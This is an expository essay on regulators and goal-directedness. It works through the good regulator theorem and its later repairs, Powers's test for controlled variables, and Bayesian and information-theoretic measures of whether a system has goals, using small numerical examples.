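Conant and Ashby considered error-controlled regulators like MacKay's heater inferior. When a stream of ice-cold air blows past a cow, they wrote, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and acts before the blood has cooled. The brain centre that responds to the blood's temperature is only a backup. A regulator that acts on causes need not compare an outcome with a criterion. But it needs the right list of responses, and an animal that learns the list by trial and error must somehow register which trials have succeeded.

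### When a regulator has to keep a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary of the good regulator paper "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that copied the state as its output would count as a model. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) similarly concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

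Wentworth made the regulator respond to evidence about the state instead of the state itself. He also replaced low entropy with high expected utility, so that some outcomes count as better than others. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had worked out the probability of each state from the evidence and used only those probabilities to choose its response. It need not calculate them, because a fixed table of responses to the evidence would work just as well.

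He then described conditions in which the regulator must store the probabilities. It receives some information early and some later, and the later information determines which of many decision problems it faces. It has to store what matters from the early information, using as little memory as possible.

Suppose a machine receives one of four weather reports each morning. It does not learn which plants are outdoors until the evening, when it decides whether to cover them. Tender plants are worth covering if the chance of frost is above 40 per cent, and hardy ones if it is above 75 per cent.

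| Morning report | Chance of frost | Cover tender plants? | Cover hardy plants? | What the machine must store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes | note 1 |
| B | 90% | yes | yes | note 1 |
| C | 60% | yes | no | note 2 |
| D | 20% | no | no | note 3 |

The machine needs three notes, one for each chance of frost. It doesn't need to record whether it received report A or B, because both give the same chance. If the plants were always tender, it would need only two notes, since reports A, B and C would all lead to the same decision. Wentworth requires the possible decisions to be varied enough to separate every pair of different probabilities. The smallest sufficient memory then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, so it deserves the name "model" much more than Conant and Ashby's mapping does.

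Even here, the machine stores a representation of the weather, not of its goal. The thresholds of 40 and 75 per cent come from the value of the plants, which Wentworth takes as given. His repair also does not cover many regulators, because a system with plenty of memory or only one kind of decision to make need not store the probabilities in this form.

### A model in the eye of an observer

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that covers every regulator, including simple robots that seem to have no model. It does this by redefining what it means to have a model. Under the new definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

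The definition starts with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of combined states of the two. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This is close to Ashby's idea of stability within a region. The same group determines which beliefs an observer attributes to the agent. When the agent is in a particular internal state, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that accompany that internal state in the group.

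Suppose, for example, that a room warms by 1°C a minute while a heater is on and cools by 1°C a minute while it is off. A sensor reports "low" at 19°C or below, which turns the heater on; "high" at 21°C or above, which turns it off; and "middle" at 20°C, which leaves it as it is. If the heater is on at 19°C, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on, and stays between 19 and 21°C. When the heater is on, the temperature is 19 or 20°C, and when it is off, the temperature is 20 or 21°C, which gives the beliefs in this table.

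| Heater | Belief before | Expected after a minute | Sensor reports | So the room must be at | Heater and belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | middle | 20 | on: 19 or 20 |
| on | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | high | 21 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | middle | 20 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | low | 19 | on: 19 or 20 |

In every row, the belief afterwards includes the temperature a careful reasoner would infer. It may be vaguer, as in the first row, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. They prove that such an interpretation is always possible for a good regulator, and that any agent with suitable beliefs and norms is a good regulator.

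The observer's interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. A detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues count both as regulators with models, but they see little reason to take the doorstop's model seriously.

The observer supplies the good set, so the theorem does not locate a goal inside the agent. For the heater, an observer could choose 19 to 21°C or 0 to 100°C, and the theorem would hold either way. A range of 19 to 20°C would not work, because the room keeps reaching 21°C. Virgo and colleagues say that for an organism, the good set may stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. They also mention the enactive alternative, in which the good set would contain all the states in which the system still exists.

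A model of this kind is easily mistaken for a part inside the system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises the 1970 theorem as saying that effective controllers must internally model their environment, a stronger claim than Conant and Ashby proved. It describes the 2025 version more accurately, as attributing a model to the system by interpretation rather than finding an intrinsic representation in it.

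### Powers's test for a controlled variable

The American control theorist William Powers agreed with MacKay. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that an animal acts to keep its perceptions close to internal reference signals, which play the same role as MacKay's criterion. Higher levels of the nervous system set the reference signals for lower ones. If this is right, an animal's movements will vary a great deal while what it perceives stays nearly constant.

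Powers turned this into a test. The experimenter guesses which variable the animal controls, predicts how a disturbance would change the variable if the animal did nothing, then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, the experimenter finds out what cancelled the effect and checks that the cancelling stops when the animal can no longer perceive the variable.

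Powers often demonstrated the test with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end and a volunteer holds the other, and the volunteer secretly decides what to do. Suppose the volunteer keeps the knot over a dot on the table. The experimenter might guess instead that the volunteer is mirroring the experimenter's hand. If the two bands are equally stiff, both explanations predict the same movements, so the experimenter has to replace one band with a stiffer one to tell them apart.

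Let *e* and *v* be the distances that the experimenter and the volunteer move their ends to the right. If the experimenter's band is *a* times as stiff as the volunteer's, the knot moves

(*a* × *e* + *v*) / (*a* + 1)

In both rows below, the experimenter moves 6 cm to the right.

| Bands | Knot if the volunteer does nothing | If the volunteer controls the knot | If the volunteer mirrors the hand |
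|---|---|---|---|
| equally stiff, *a* = 1 | 3 cm right | hand 6 cm left, knot stays | hand 6 cm left, knot stays |
| experimenter's twice as stiff, *a* = 2 | 4 cm right | hand 12 cm left, knot stays | hand 6 cm left, knot 2 cm right |

A real volunteer will be a little inaccurate. If the knot moves 0.4 cm in the second row instead of the expected 4 cm, the volunteer has cancelled 90 per cent of the disturbance, which is strong evidence that they are controlling the knot. The experimenter can then hide the knot under a card. If the knot starts to drift, the volunteer was relying on seeing it.

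The test is a good answer to Scheffler's problem of several goals, as long as an experimenter can disturb the candidates separately. Some freshwater plankton move up and down every day. Okasha discusses Wright's claim that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can test with lamps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the light halves with every metre of depth and that the plankton stay at 5 metres, where they receive 100 units. If a lamp doubles the light at the surface, they will receive 200 units unless they move, and going down one metre will restore the 100. If they go down one metre in a tank without predators, they are controlling light. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators, so the variable an experimenter identifies with the test may differ from the advantage that explains why the behaviour exists.

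The test can also exclude a marble in a bowl, provided the experimenter accounts for the bowl's slope when predicting the effect of a sideways push. The marble then moves as far as expected. An experimenter who forgot the slope would wrongly conclude that the marble was resisting.

However, passing the test does not show that the system contains a stored target. The cross-wired robot passes because it keeps the difference in light between its two sides near zero, and the robot with a stored value passes because it keeps the light level at 500. Powers would attribute a reference signal to both, but the cross-wired robot has no separate part for this signal. If an experimenter uses only small disturbances, the homeostat's switches will also seem to do nothing, because they respond only beyond 45°.

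### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to infer an object's goals by observing it without intervening. They compared two ways of describing the object. A "device" description specifies how the object responds to each input, whereas an "agent" description specifies what it is trying to optimise. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the object's behaviour, and illustrated the method with an object moving on a grid.

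In a simplified version, an object starts to the left of a lamp and reaches it in six steps to the right. According to the agent description, the object takes each step towards the lamp with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random. According to the device description, it goes right with probability 0.9, wherever the lamp is. Both descriptions give the six steps the same probability, 0.9⁶ or about 0.53, so the steps don't favour either description.

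Now suppose that the object starts to the right of the lamp and takes two steps to the left. The agent description gives this a probability of 0.81, while the device description gives each step a probability of 1/30. The two steps therefore multiply the support for the agent description over the device description by 729. As in Powers's test, the evidence comes from a change of circumstances, but here the observer only has to wait for the change to occur.

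A more complicated device description would do better, such as one saying that the object goes right when the lamp is on its right and left when the lamp is on its left. This predicts the movements just as well as the agent description, so an observer cannot choose between them from the behaviour alone, and the answer depends on which the observer considered more probable beforehand. Observers often give shorter descriptions higher prior probability. If each additional binary digit halves the probability, a device description ten digits longer than the agent description starts out 1,024 times less probable. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. This definition of agency is relative, as the paper's subtitle indicates, and calling an object an agent means that a description in terms of goals is economical, not that the object contains a goal.

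### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score for how much attributing goals to a system helps to predict its behaviour. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps with prediction.

In the main example, a mouse starts between two places, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. For many degrees of success at getting the cheese, from always to never, the calculation finds the most random behaviour that would produce exactly that much success, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. It then selects the behaviour that best predicts what the mouse actually does and measures how much better it predicts than a coin toss.

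Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigns is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

For a coin toss, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for getting the cheese.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
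|---|---|
| always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| half the time | 0 |
| never | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that never goes towards the cheese is as predictable as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The score does not depend on the units used to measure the cheese's value, and it is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect.

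Scheffler's difficulties reappear here as scores of zero. A cat whose mousehole is always empty scores zero for catching mice, because nothing it does can affect whether it catches one. The cat can get a positive score if the observer also includes occupied mouseholes, but the alchemist will score zero for making gold however many furnaces the observer includes.

The measure also makes it hard to choose among several goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for that goal fell, because success was now easier and therefore weaker evidence of a goal. Flint requires the target to be small for a similar reason. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always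 headed for the nearest goal square, so it seemed to have a narrower goal than the one they had given it.

They also proved that a system can score at least as highly for a means as for its end. If a rabbit runs to its burrow to be safe, and running affects its safety only by getting it to the burrow, then its score for reaching the burrow cannot be lower than its score for being safe. An observer therefore could not conclude from a high score that the burrow was what the rabbit ultimately wanted.

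A high score also does not distinguish a mouse from a marble. Suppose someone places a marble to the left or right of the centre of a bowl with equal probability, and we treat the direction it rolls as its decision. It rolls towards the centre every time, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The calculation assumes that some variable is a decision and does not test that assumption.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on which variables an observer chooses, and that two almost identical systems may score very differently if they are in different circumstances. They suggest that looking inside a system could avoid both problems, although methods for doing so were still at an early stage for artificial neural networks. Looking inside is already practical for simple machines. Unlike the cross-wired robot, which has no such number, the lamp-seeking robot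 may store the number 500, and an engineer can test this by changing it to 400 and seeing whether the robot now stops further from the lamp.
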